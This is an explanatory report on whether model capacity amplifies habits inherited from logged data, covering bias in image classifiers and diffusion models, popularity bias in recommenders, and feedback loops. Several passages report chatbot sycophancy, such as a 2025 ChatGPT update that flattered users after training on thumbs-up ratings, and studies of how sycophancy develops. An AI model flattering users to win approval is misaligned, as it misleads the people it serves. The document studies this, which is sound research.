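# Does Greater Model Capacity Amplify Behavior Inherited from Logged Interaction Data?

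## What the question means and how it can be measured

In machine learning, a log is a stored record of the inputs a system received, the outputs it produced and, often, how people responded. Developers use logs to train later systems. The earlier system that produced the logged outputs is called the logging policy or the behavior policy. A policy is any rule that picks an output for a given input, so a recommender choosing which film to show and a chatbot choosing its reply are both policies.

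A model that learns from a log can pick up the logging policy's habits along with whatever useful knowledge the log holds. If a company trains a new chatbot on logs from an old one that flattered users, the new one may flatter them too. The new model is often larger, so the question is how size affects the habit. A larger model might copy it more exactly, exaggerate it, or be good enough at the underlying task to drop it. We need definitions to tell these outcomes apart, because a rate of flattery that rises with model size can come from better copying as well as from exaggeration.

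### How outputs become training data

Click logs are an old example of logged interaction data. A news site shows a reader a handful of headlines, records which one the reader opened, and trains its next ranking model on millions of such records. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) calls these records "bandit feedback", meaning that they contain the reader's response to what the system displayed and typically nothing about the headlines it could have displayed instead. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, every input comes with a correct answer.

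Chat transcripts work in a similar way. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025, and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. The reactions stored with a chat can take many forms. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains on the heart emoji that users attach to replies they love, and lists other usable signals, such as thumbs up or down, whether the user keeps talking, and whether the user comes back the next day. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a method that learns from what users write back, without needing a feedback button.

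Sometimes no user is involved. In distillation, one model (the teacher) produces answers or probabilities, and another (the student) learns to match them. All the models in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) were trained this way. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities over 256 sampled candidates. Training data that a model produces is called synthetic data, and it can include whole documents. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen2.5 models produced trillions of tokens of textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and code to train the Qwen3 models.

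The web is an unintended log of model outputs. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of an image tagger whose users post their automatically tagged photos online, where the developer later collects them to train the next tagger. Text now follows the same path on a large scale. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable webpages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 a year in the two years before. They conclude that earlier language models increasingly shape the style and norms of newer ones. Web text is the hardest log to use for studying inheritance because pages seldom identify the model that wrote them.

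### Influence patterns

Many inherited habits, such as frequent use of semicolons, are harmless. The habits that matter most here are influence patterns, which are regular ways a system's outputs change what users choose, believe or rate highly. Examples include placing popular items at the top of a page and sycophancy, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) defines as a language model's tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs.

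Logs record an influence pattern together with its apparent success, unlike a stylistic habit such as frequent use of semicolons. A flattering reply is recorded with a thumbs-up, and a popular film is recorded with a click that it may have received because it was first in the row. The training data therefore contains both examples of the pattern and imperfect evidence that it works.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how convincing such evidence can look. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and OpenAI later observed that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. A small trial before launch had seemed to show that users liked the new version, so sycophancy would have looked like an improvement in the trial's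 records. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

The success is only "apparent" for two reasons. A rating records how the user felt about a reply at that moment, which is a poor guide to whether the reply was true or helped the user. The log also lacks the rating that the same user would have given to a candid reply. If the logging policy rarely gave candid replies, a later model will have few records from which to learn that users liked those too.

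### Reproduction, amplification and the capacity effect

Let *b* be the rate of a behavior: the share of outputs that show it, over a fixed set of inputs and by a fixed test. Then

amplification = *b*(model) − *b*(log).

A result near zero is reproduction: the new model shows the behavior about as often as the log does. A positive result is amplification in the ordinary sense of the word, and a negative one means that the behavior has weakened. The capacity effect is the change in amplification when only the model's size changes and the log stays the same:

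capacity effect = [*b*(large) − *b*(log)] − [*b*(small) − *b*(log)] = *b*(large) − *b*(small).

The log's rate of the behavior cancels out when we compare two models of different sizes trained the same way on the same private log. An outsider can therefore measure the effect of capacity without seeing the log, but would need the log's rate to tell whether either model amplifies the behavior.

Suppose a log in which 60% of the answers are flattering, and three models that learn from it.

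| Model | *b*(model) | *b*(log) | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 60% | −10 points |
| Medium | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Large | 75% | 60% | +15 points |

The capacity effect is positive at each step, 10 points from small to medium and 15 from medium to large. Only the large model amplifies the pattern in the data, since the small one has not fully learned it and the medium one matches it. A chart of the three rates without the 60% line would show flattery increasing with model size, and a reader could easily mistake the whole rise for amplification.

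The average can also stay the same while behavior toward particular groups changes. Suppose a log has equal numbers of novices and experts, and the logged responses flattered 90% of the novices and 30% of the experts. A model that flatters 60% of each group reproduces the overall rate, but it flatters novices less and experts more. *b* is therefore worth computing separately for any group of users that matters.

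Published studies measure amplification from different baselines. Taori and Hashimoto compare a model's outputs with the original human-made data, even after several rounds in which model outputs have entered the training set. They use the absolute difference, so a decrease also counts as amplification. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) passed traits such as sycophancy down a chain of models and compared each model with the first, or "seed", model. A judge model scored the strength of the trait up to 100, and they counted a run as amplification only if the score rose at least 15 points above the seed's in the fourth round or later, a threshold chosen to exceed the noise in the judge's scores. The choice of baseline can determine whether a result counts as amplification. If human writers flattered 40% of the time, the first chatbot 60%, and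 a second chatbot trained on the first one's log also 60%, then the second shows no amplification relative to its log but is 20 points above the human data.

Amplification also depends on how a model turns probabilities into outputs. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of healthcare workers that give no clue whether the person is a doctor or a nurse, in a dataset where two-thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model that samples from its learned probabilities will output "nurse" two-thirds of the time. A model with the same probabilities that always outputs the most likely label will output "nurse" every time, which amplifies the bias by 33 points. Any comparison between model sizes therefore has to use the same output method throughout.

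### Capacity and the interpolation threshold

A model's capacity is the complexity of the patterns it can fit. Researchers usually report it as the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), or as the width or depth of the network. These only approximate capacity, because the same network can fit more if it trains for longer. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) therefore uses "effective model complexity", which is roughly the largest number of examples that the whole training procedure can fit with almost no error. A billion-parameter model that is large relative to a log of ten thousand conversations can be small relative to a log of ten billion.

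The interpolation threshold is the size at which a model can first fit a given amount of training data exactly. Errors on new cases often peak near this threshold and fall again as models grow further, a pattern that *Fit without fear* (2021) and much other work call double descent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a model at the threshold has just enough freedom to fit the sample, which can make it extremely sensitive to noise. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that a complete theory exists only for simpler models. The threshold matters for inheritance because classifiers that fit their data exactly tend to reproduce its rates, even when they always give their most likely answer. Taori and Hashimoto applied this to GPT-2, a small language model whose outputs had filled up with quotation marks over successive rounds of training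 on its own text. When they trained it five times as long, until it nearly memorized its data, the final count fell from 5.7 quotation marks per output to 0.8. The experiment varied training time, not model size, but it gives a reason to think that extra capacity could sometimes reduce amplification.

### Imitation and reward optimization

A model can learn from a log by imitation, which means learning to produce the logged outputs, or by reward optimization, which means learning to produce whatever earns the best response. Suppose that in the earlier log, where 60% of answers were flattering, users gave a thumbs-up to 80% of the flattering answers and 70% of the candid ones, whatever the topic. A perfect imitator that samples its answers would flatter 60% of the time, while a perfect optimizer of thumbs-up would always flatter, because flattery is more likely to earn a thumbs-up on every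 question. More capacity should bring an imitator closer to the log's rate, and an optimizer closer to whatever behavior earns the most reward, however common that behavior is in the log.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual form of imitation for chatbots. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In SFT, they then train it further on example prompts with good responses, raising the probability of each response. OpenAI says its examples come from "humans or existing models", so SFT may already involve learning from another system's outputs.

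Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. A setting, usually written β, controls how strongly the method keeps the model near its starting point. DPO does not use a separate model of what people like. If the preferred response is the more flattering one in most pairs, DPO pushes the model toward flattery without aiming to match how often flattery occurred in the log.

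A reward model is trained to predict which responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists reward models built from human feedback alongside rewards for code that runs and for correct mathematics, so approval need not be the only target. When training uses a reward model, changing the reward model's size is a different experiment from changing the chatbot's size.

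### Why product releases do not isolate size

Measuring the effect of capacity requires models that differ only in size, and commercial model families seldom meet this condition. The four models in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* have 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and were trained on 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion tokens respectively, so the largest was trained on seven times as much data as the smallest. Post-training, the work done after pretraining, can differ too. In the Qwen3 family, the flagship models went through a four-stage process, while the small ones were distilled from the large ones. A difference in flattery between a small Qwen3 model and a large one could therefore come from size or from post-training.

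Parameter count is an even less reliable measure of ability across model generations, because data and training methods can change so much. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), a model with an effective 2.3 billion parameters roughly matches the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model on standard tests. Pretraining loss, the standard measure of how well a raw model predicts text, is also a limited measure. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to act as an assistant.

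Post-training can change sycophancy substantially without any change in model size. Yang and colleagues tested three open models at each stage of training, including SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters throughout. Between the end of pretraining and the finished model, SmolLM3's sycophancy score rose from 41.2% to 74.5% on a test of social flattery, but fell from 65.9% to 42.6% on a test of whether it abandons correct answers under pressure. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, also found differences between types of sycophancy across 13 checkpoints (saved stages of training). Every base model showed deference to claims in the prompt, but dropping a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent until post-training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which covers 741 checkpoints from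 30 lines of models, concludes that how much a model yields to users depends on what it is trained on.

A fair test would take several sizes of one model family, all pretrained on the same data, and train them on the same log with the same method. It would sample and judge their outputs in the same way and repeat each run to see how much the results vary by chance. It would also measure each model before training on the log. Suppose the large model in the worked example already flattered 70% of the time after pretraining, and the small one 20%. If they still ended at 75% and 50%, the large model would have moved only 5 points toward the log's rate, compared with 30 for the small one, and most of the large model's flattery would not have come from the log.

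## Image classifiers trained on biased labels

Image classification comes close to the fair test described in the last section, because researchers can put a bias of known strength into a dataset and then train networks of many sizes on it. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) did this in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, varying the depth and width of their networks. Their dataset, which stands in for the interaction log, sets how often each label goes with each kind of image. The experiments measure whether a trained network's labels show a weaker or stronger association than the dataset does.

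### A bias of known strength

The experiments on capacity used CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. To create a yes-or-no task, Hall and colleagues labeled a random half of the classes "positive" and the rest "negative". They then created two groups of images by inverting the colors of some and leaving the rest unchanged. Inversion has no causal connection with what a photograph shows, so a network whose labels depend on it is relying on the bias the researchers introduced.

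A parameter, ε (epsilon), sets the strength of that bias. The researchers inverted positive images at a rate of 1/2 − ε and negative images at a rate of 1/2 + ε. With ε = 0, inversion carries no information about the label. With ε = 0.5, every negative image is inverted and no positive one is, so inversion alone identifies the label. With ε = 0.3, 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones are inverted.

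To compare a network's labels with the true ones, they used a measure called BiasAmp, which Wang and Russakovsky had devised. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) describes it as the first measure able to separate the directions of amplification in classification: here, the influence of group on label from the influence of label on group. For each pairing of a group with a label, it takes the share of the group to which the model gives that label and subtracts the share that really has it. The difference counts as positive if it strengthens the association in the data and as negative if it weakens it. BiasAmp is the average over all the pairings:

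BiasAmp = (1 / (|*A*| × |*T*|)) × Σ [*y*Δ − (1 − *y*)Δ]

Δ = Pr(model gives label *t* | group *a*) − Pr(true label is *t* | group *a*)

*A* is the set of groups, *T* is the set of labels, and the sum runs over every pair of a group *a* and a label *t*. For each pair, *y* is 1 if the group and label occur together more often than they would by chance, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose ε = 0.3, so that 20% of inverted images and 80% of untouched ones are positive. If a network labels 15% of the inverted images and 85% of the untouched ones as positive, each of the four differences is five points in the direction of the bias, and BiasAmp is 0.05. A score of zero would mean that the network reproduced the bias without amplifying it. The networks always output the label to which they assigned the highest probability.

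### The V-shaped relation

The base model was a residual network, a common design for image recognition, with 110 layers and 16 channels in its first layer. Each channel detects one kind of visual feature, and more channels make a wider network. In three separate experiments, Hall and colleagues varied depth from 8 to 110 layers, width from 4 to 64 channels, and weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻². Stronger weight decay lowers capacity without removing parameters. They trained 20 networks at each setting, which let them estimate how much the results varied by chance.

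In all three experiments, amplification was high in the networks with the least capacity, fell as capacity grew, and then rose again, even though the data stayed the same. Networks with too little capacity could amplify the bias even more than the largest ones did.

Hall and colleagues suggest a different cause for each arm of the V. A network with little capacity can extract only simple features. Inversion is easier to detect than the content of a photograph, so the network relies on inversion to choose a label. A network with a lot of capacity can detect both, but using inversion alongside content still reduces its training loss by making it more confident in correct answers. On a borderline photograph, the added weight on inversion can change the label.

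Hall and colleagues looked for signs of the second cause by measuring overconfidence. A network is overconfident if, for instance, fewer than 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. As overconfidence rose, amplification increased among the higher-capacity networks and decreased among the low-capacity ones. This pattern fits the proposed explanation, but it is only a correlation, and the researchers call the overall relation weak.

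Accuracy kept rising with depth and width up to the largest networks tested, but the most accurate network was not the one that amplified bias least. Accuracy was highest with a weight decay of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, whereas amplification was lowest at 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, nearly three times as strong a penalty. A developer who tunes a model only for accuracy could therefore miss the setting that copies the data's bias most closely.

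### Which signal is easier to learn

The explanation for the left arm assumes that the group is easy to recognize. It was easy here, as a network trained to detect inversion in CIFAR-100 images did so with 96% accuracy. To vary the difficulty, Hall and colleagues replaced inversion with blends of two photographs. The first photograph determined the label, the second marked the group, and a mixing weight set how visible each one was. When the group photograph was faint, networks weakened the bias. Amplification began to grow once the group photograph was more visible than the label photograph, and it became positive as the group photograph came to dominate.

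This matters for influence patterns, because a pattern is often easier to detect than the quality it goes with. In a chat log, agreement with the user is probably easier to recognize than accuracy. In a record of film choices, popularity is easier to learn than an individual's taste, so low-dimensional recommenders might show something like the left arm. In such cases a small model would probably exaggerate the pattern, and some extra capacity would help.

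Training time also had a large effect. With ε = 0.3, amplification was strongest early in training and declined as the network learned to recognize the photographs. It crept up again each time the researchers cut the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made at each step. They then swapped the roles, so that the network labeled whether a photograph was inverted and the photograph's content marked the group. Early in training, the network's bias was now weaker than the bias in the data, as expected if networks learn the easy signal first. Two networks of different sizes that stop after the same number of passes through the data may be at different stages of this process, so part of an apparent capacity effect can come from training time.

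Hall and colleagues also varied the amount of data, training the 110-layer network on between 10% and 100% of the images with the same number of updates each time. Amplification was lower with either the full set or very little data than with a moderately reduced set. They attribute the lower amplification with very little data to overfitting, because a network that has learned the quirks of a few images may never learn the general association it would otherwise amplify.

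A mathematical analysis supports only one arm of the V-shaped pattern. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) studied linear models trained on data from two groups. It divided the gap in error between the groups under one shared model by the gap when each group has its own model, and counted a ratio above 1 as amplification. When regularization and training time were varied, models with more parameters than training examples generally amplified the gap, and models with fewer generally had ratios below 1. Strong regularization or a short training time brought the ratio close to 1. In some settings, amplification peaked at the interpolation threshold, where the number of parameters equals the number of examples.

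These results match those of Hall and colleagues for large models but not for small ones. The setup may explain the difference. The ratio compares errors, while BiasAmp compares how often each group receives each label. The two groups in this part of the analysis were also equal in size, with no spurious correlation like the one between inversion and label, so a small model had no shortcut to use, and the left arm of the V probably depends on one.

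### When a model's labels become training data

Hall and colleagues measured a single step from data to model. Taori and Hashimoto studied what happens when the model's labels are added back to the dataset. They train the first model on human-labeled examples. In each round, they add *m* new examples labeled by people and *k* labeled by the current model, then retrain from scratch on everything collected so far. The mix of inputs stays the same throughout, so in the image-tagging case, people keep taking the same kinds of photographs and only the tags drift.

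Whether the drift stays small depends on a property called consistent calibration. A training method is consistently calibrated with error δ (delta) if, on average, the bias of the models it produces is within δ of the bias in their training data. This has to hold for any labels, because the labels change from round to round. Amplification in each round is then at most δ in either direction.

Taori and Hashimoto proved that the loop then has a limit. If δ does not grow as the dataset grows, the model's bias never moves further from that of the original human data than

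((*m* + *k*) / *m*) × δ,

however many rounds there are. The limit exists because fresh human labels pull the dataset back toward where it started. Each batch of model labels carries the dataset's current bias plus up to δ more. Each batch of human labels carries the original bias, so its pull gets stronger as the dataset drifts. The two effects balance when the dataset has moved by (*k*/*m*) × δ. The next model can add up to δ of its own, which gives the total.

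Suppose δ is 0.02, or two percentage points. With equal amounts of human and model data, the limit is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. With nine times as much model data as human data, it is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. If people add no new labels, *m* is zero and the formula sets no limit.

### Sampling and the likeliest label

The size of δ depends heavily on how a model turns probabilities into labels. In the earlier example of ambiguous doctor-or-nurse photographs, δ is 33 points for a model that always gives the most likely label and zero for one that samples labels from the correct probabilities.

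Repeated rounds of labeling make the difference permanent. Suppose people and the model label equal numbers of new photographs in each round, and people label 67% of theirs "nurse". If the model labels all of its photographs "nurse", the combined batch has 83% "nurse" labels, and the share in the full dataset climbs toward 83% as batches are added. If the model samples its labels instead, each batch has 67% "nurse" labels and the dataset stays at 67%.

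Sampling is less accurate than always giving the most common label, which helps to explain why classifiers rarely use it. On these photographs, always answering "nurse" is right 67% of the time. Sampling is right only 56% of the time, because it sometimes says "doctor" when the answer is "nurse" and the reverse. When a classifier cannot tell photographs apart, always giving the most common label gets the most labels right but distorts the overall rate of each label.

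In real image tasks, the distortion ranged from slight to severe. Taori and Hashimoto first used a dataset in which half of the images were dogs. The model's share of "dog" labels rose over the loop by only 0.8 percentage points when it labeled 80% of the new examples, and by 0.3 points when it labeled half of them. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset was growing.

The second task was to describe what people in photographs were doing and who they were. In activities where about 70% of the labels were female, the first model already answered "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when 80% of the labels came from models and 95% when half did. Activities with a male majority moved the other way, so an average over all activities could have hidden much of the change. The theoretical limit was too high to be useful, because five times the initial error of about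 20 points is 100 points.

### Why an overfitted model can behave like a sampler

The dog classifier also always gave its most likely label, yet its label rates stayed close to those in the data. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to the tendency of classifiers that fit their training data exactly to reproduce its label rates. Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that this tendency, which they call distributional generalization, holds within sets of similar images.

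A simpler method shows how this can happen without any randomness in the output. It labels each new photograph by copying the label of the most similar training photograph. A third of the ambiguous healthcare photographs in the training data have the label "doctor", so about a third of new ones will most resemble a "doctor" photograph and receive that label. If the method instead took a majority vote among the 100 most similar photographs, it would answer "nurse" almost every time. An overfitted network behaves more like the copying method, because it has stored the individual labels instead of averaging over them.

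Taori and Hashimoto tested the idea on GPT-2 small, which they trained to complete sentences from the web. They compared nucleus sampling, which picks each token at random from the most probable candidates, with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole. The model wrote 80% of the new text in each round. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per output had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The increase under beam search exceeded the theoretical limit they had estimated from the first model's error. The limit was not guaranteed to hold, because beam search may not have been consistently calibrated.

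The overfitted model from the previous section, which ended at only 0.8, also used beam search. Its count grew by a factor of 1.4 over the rounds, compared with 2.3 before. The rate of toxic outputs, scored by a separate classifier, also came closer to the rate under nucleus sampling.

This stability came with a large loss in quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, rose from 32 to 599. A quarter of the five-token sequences the model wrote appeared in its training data, compared with 11% for ordinary beam search and 2% for nucleus sampling. The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but the resulting model is too poor to use. Taori and Hashimoto also ran the ordinary loop with the medium and large versions of GPT-2. Beam search again amplified repetition much more than sampling did, so the choice of output method mattered at all three sizes.

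The conjecture applies to the right arm of the V. Networks can reliably recognize inversion, so a large network that fits its training labels exactly should give each group roughly the same mix of labels as the data. This is consistent with a rise of a few points at high capacity, but not with a steep one. The conjecture also suggests that the comparison depends on the amount of data. Extra capacity may bring a classifier closer to reproducing that mix when it can memorize a small dataset, but developers often do not train language models until they fit their data exactly.

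### Depth in image generators

Sampling preserves a rate only if the model has learned the right probabilities. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) found that depth can distort these probabilities too. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, so different noise gives a different image. They trained diffusion models on celebrity photographs, 58.32% of which showed women, and generated 10,000 images. The models differed in their number of encoding blocks, which compress an image into a more abstract form.

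| Encoding blocks | Women in generated images | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.67% | +1.35 points |
| 2, with many more parameters | 59.15% | +0.83 points |
| 3 | 60.82% | +2.50 points |
| 4 | 62.78% | +4.46 points |
| 5 | 69.64% | +11.32 points |
| 6 | 71.15% | +12.83 points |

The enlarged two-block model had almost as many parameters as the six-block one but stayed close to the data, so depth, rather than parameter count alone, caused the amplification in this experiment. In the classifiers, by contrast, width also produced a V. Each model generated 10,000 images, so random variation in generation would shift the result by about one point either way, far too little to explain the results for five and six blocks.

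Hakemi and colleagues explain the effect by comparing diffusion models to programs that look up similar training images. A shallow model draws on a few stored images at a time, much like a program that copies one neighbor. In a deep model, more abstract representations merge many images together, and the blend tends to look like the majority, much like the result of a majority vote. The same pattern appeared in their models trained on handwritten sixes and nines, where the shallowest roughly matched the proportions in the data and deeper ones overproduced the more common digit.

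Sampling also failed to prevent amplification when Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, repeatedly trained a language model of half a billion parameters on biographies sampled from the model itself. Over five rounds, a measure of gender gaps in recognizing people's professions rose from 13.18 to 19.38.

### Tests on larger models

The V-shaped relation and the stability limit are 2022 results from networks that are tiny by current standards. The broadest later test of size, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), covers 194 public models that match images with text, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. It measures worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group it handles worst. In one test, the model has to recognize hair color, and the hardest group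 is usually blond men, who are rare in the data. In the other, it has to tell city cars from country cars, and the background and a nearby object may both point to the wrong answer.

Sarridis and colleagues found 11 sets of models that differed only in size, which gave 26 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model. The larger model was better at ordinary image recognition in 25 of them, by an average of 2.63 points. Its worst-group accuracy was lower by an average of 0.56 points on hair color and 4.22 points on cars, although on cars it was higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13.

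The car results do not follow a consistent V shape. In one family, worst-group accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% as the models grew, so the second-smallest model did worst. In another, it rose from 52.8% to 79.2% and then fell to 58.4%, so the middle size did best. If there is a best capacity for resisting shortcuts, it seems to depend on the model family and its training data.

Other results from the same study suggest an explanation similar to the one for the right arm. Across all the models, model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy on cars whose surroundings matched them, but only 0.16 when both the background and the object conflicted with the car. Larger models seem to get better at using context, which helps when the context is right. Training set size had a correlation of at least 0.5 with accuracy in both cases. The models learned from image and text pairs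 collected from the web, and worst-group accuracy does not measure how biased those pairs were. The study therefore shows that increasing model size is an unreliable remedy, but it cannot establish whether any model amplified the bias in its data.

A test on translation also went against the idea that more capacity corrects a bias. *Penalizing Length* (2025) compared three sizes of MetricX-24, a model that scores translation quality, all trained on the same skewed data. If the smallest had favored short translations because it lacked the capacity to separate length from quality, the larger ones should have favored them less. Averaged over translations from English, the preference for the shorter version was 51.6%, 53.8% and 54.7% from smallest to largest. The differences are small, and individual languages went in both directions, but the averages show no sign of the improvement that the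 left arm of the V would predict.

There is weaker evidence of the same pattern in language models. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that larger models within a family usually favored one social group over another more strongly when asked to compare them. Models in a family can differ in training as well as size, so this result does not isolate the effect of capacity. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) found that a model with 6.9 billion parameters made more assumptions about people's gender than one with 160 million, even when the text left gender open. Stopping the larger model's training early could raise its fairness score by 92.5% while lowering its accuracy on a word-prediction test by 1.7%. As with the image classifiers, a comparison between two sizes therefore depends partly on when training stops.

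## Recommender systems trained on records of user choices

Unlike the image classifiers in the last section, a recommender influences its own training data, because users can only choose from what it shows them. The logged clicks therefore reflect the earlier recommender's selections as well as users' tastes, a distortion known as exposure bias.

Suppose a recommender shows film A to 900 people and film B to 100. If 10% of the first group and 20% of the second click, the log contains 90 clicks on A and 20 on B. A looks more than four times as popular, although B appeals to twice the share of people who see it. A film that the recommender never showed has no clicks, so in a log that records only clicks, it looks the same as a film that everyone dislikes.

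A new model that learns from these counts will probably show A even more often, which makes the next log more lopsided. *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025) describes this cycle, in which recommenders show popular items more often than the data warrants. Researchers call this popularity bias. In the classic type of recommender, smaller models generally have more of this bias.

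### Users and items as vectors

Matrix factorization, the classic type, treats the log as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. It gives each user and item a list of *d* numbers, called a vector. To score an item for a user, the model takes the dot product of their vectors, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Training adjusts the vectors until the scores fit the table as closely as possible. The number *d*, called the model's dimension, measures its capacity because it sets how many numbers the model can use to describe each user and item.

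Suppose four listeners have played two songs, a hit and a niche song, this many times:

| Listener | Plays in log (hit, niche) | Scores with *d* = 1 | Scores with *d* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 0 | 4, 2 | 5, 0 |
| 2 | 5, 0 | 4, 2 | 5, 0 |
| 3 | 5, 0 | 4, 2 | 5, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 8 | 4, 2 | 1, 8 |

With one dimension, a best fit gives every listener the number 2, the hit 2 and the niche song 1. All four listeners then get the same scores, so the hit ranks first for everyone. With two dimensions, the hit can have the vector (2, 1) and the niche song (1, −2), while the first three listeners have (2, 1) and the fourth has (2, −3). The fourth listener's score for the niche song is then 2 × 1 + (−3) × (−2) = 8, which matches the log.

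The hit is the favorite of 75% of listeners in the log. The one-dimensional model ranks it first for every listener, amplifying its share by 25 points. The two-dimensional model ranks it first for 75%, so the capacity effect is −25 points.

### How few dimensions limit the possible rankings

Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, point out that a one-dimensional model can produce only two rankings of its items, the order of popularity and its reverse. They proved a limit for larger models too. With *n* items, the number of different top-*K* lists that a model can produce is at most

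*n*^min(*K*, 2*d*).

The proof is geometric. For any two items, a boundary separates the user vectors that score one item higher from those that score the other higher. Together, these boundaries divide the space of user vectors into regions, each with its own ranking, and fewer dimensions allow fewer regions. With 1,000 items and two dimensions, at most 10¹² of the about 10³⁰ conceivable top-ten lists are possible. Ohsaka and Togashi also showed that, for well-placed items, the number of possible lists grows exponentially with *d*.

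A second theorem shows that if a user's vector ranks a set of popular items above a set of obscure ones, then any item whose vector lies in a certain region around the popular set also ranks above the obscure ones. The region expands as either set grows, so some popularity bias may remain however many dimensions the vectors have.

Their experiments used film ratings from MovieLens (20,108 films), the Million Song Dataset (41,140 songs) and reviews from the site Epinions (3,423 items). They varied the models' dimension from 64 to 4,096 on the first two datasets and from 8 to 512 on the third, and measured the average popularity of the items at the top of users' lists. On all three, this average was by far the highest for the models with few dimensions.

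More dimensions did not always reduce popularity bias, however. On the song data, the most accurate model also had the lowest bias, but on MovieLens, bias was lowest at 512 dimensions while accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024. The MovieLens pattern faintly resembles the V-shaped relation in image classifiers. Ohsaka and Togashi suggest that high accuracy and low bias are harder to combine on MovieLens because its log is more skewed toward popular items.

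In the same study, some pairs of models had nearly the same accuracy but differed greatly in how much of the catalog they recommended. A developer who compares only accuracy could reasonably choose the smaller, cheaper model and end up with a much narrower set of recommendations.

The gap between smaller and larger models can grow when a recommender collects its own training data. To simulate this, Ohsaka and Togashi hid half of each user's choices and trained a model on the rest. The model recommended 50 new items to each user, and the researchers added any hidden choices among them to the log and trained again. Models with more dimensions found more of the hidden choices, and their lead grew over the next few rounds. On MovieLens, the 128- and 256-dimensional models trailed the 64-dimensional one in the first round but not afterwards, so a standard one-round test would have favored the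 wrong model. On the song data, the 64-dimensional model found a fair number of each user's songs, but they came from a small part of the catalog.

The simulation could reveal only choices already in the original datasets, so it cannot show what users would have picked from items the original sites never displayed.

### Popularity as the strongest pattern in the data

A limit on the number of rankings only partly explains why the remaining rankings favor popular items. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025) offer a fuller explanation in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, using singular value decomposition, which splits a table of scores into layers. Each layer combines a pattern across users, a pattern across items and a weight called a singular value. The layer with the largest weight comes first.

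In the worked example, the first layer gives every listener a score of 4 for the hit and 2 for the niche song. For each of the first three listeners, the second layer adds 1 to the hit's score and −2 to the niche song's. For the fourth, it adds −3 and 6. The first layer's two-to-one ratio matches the ratio of total plays, 16 to 8, so this layer represents popularity and the second represents individual taste. The squared singular values are 80 and 60, so popularity has 57% of the total weight. A model with one dimension can keep only the first layer, so popularity's share rises to 100%.

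Lin and colleagues found much the same structure in real recommenders. They trained three kinds of model on MovieLens, the review site Douban and the news site Globo, and compared the item pattern in the first layer with the items' popularity. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions, was above 0.98 in almost every case. When they reduced the dimension of a matrix factorization model on MovieLens, both the first layer's share of the weight and the share of popular items in the recommendations rose.

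The resulting amplification can be large. In the Douban log, the most popular 20% of items received 86.3% of interactions, but they made up more than 99.7% of a matrix factorization model's recommendations, an increase of over 13 percentage points. Only 0.6% of items accounted for more than 63% of the recommendations.

As with the image classifiers, training time matters. The first singular value grows quickly at the start of training and the others catch up slowly, so popularity bias is worst early on. Many of the smaller singular values were still far from their final size when training ended, so a model can act as if it had fewer dimensions than it does.

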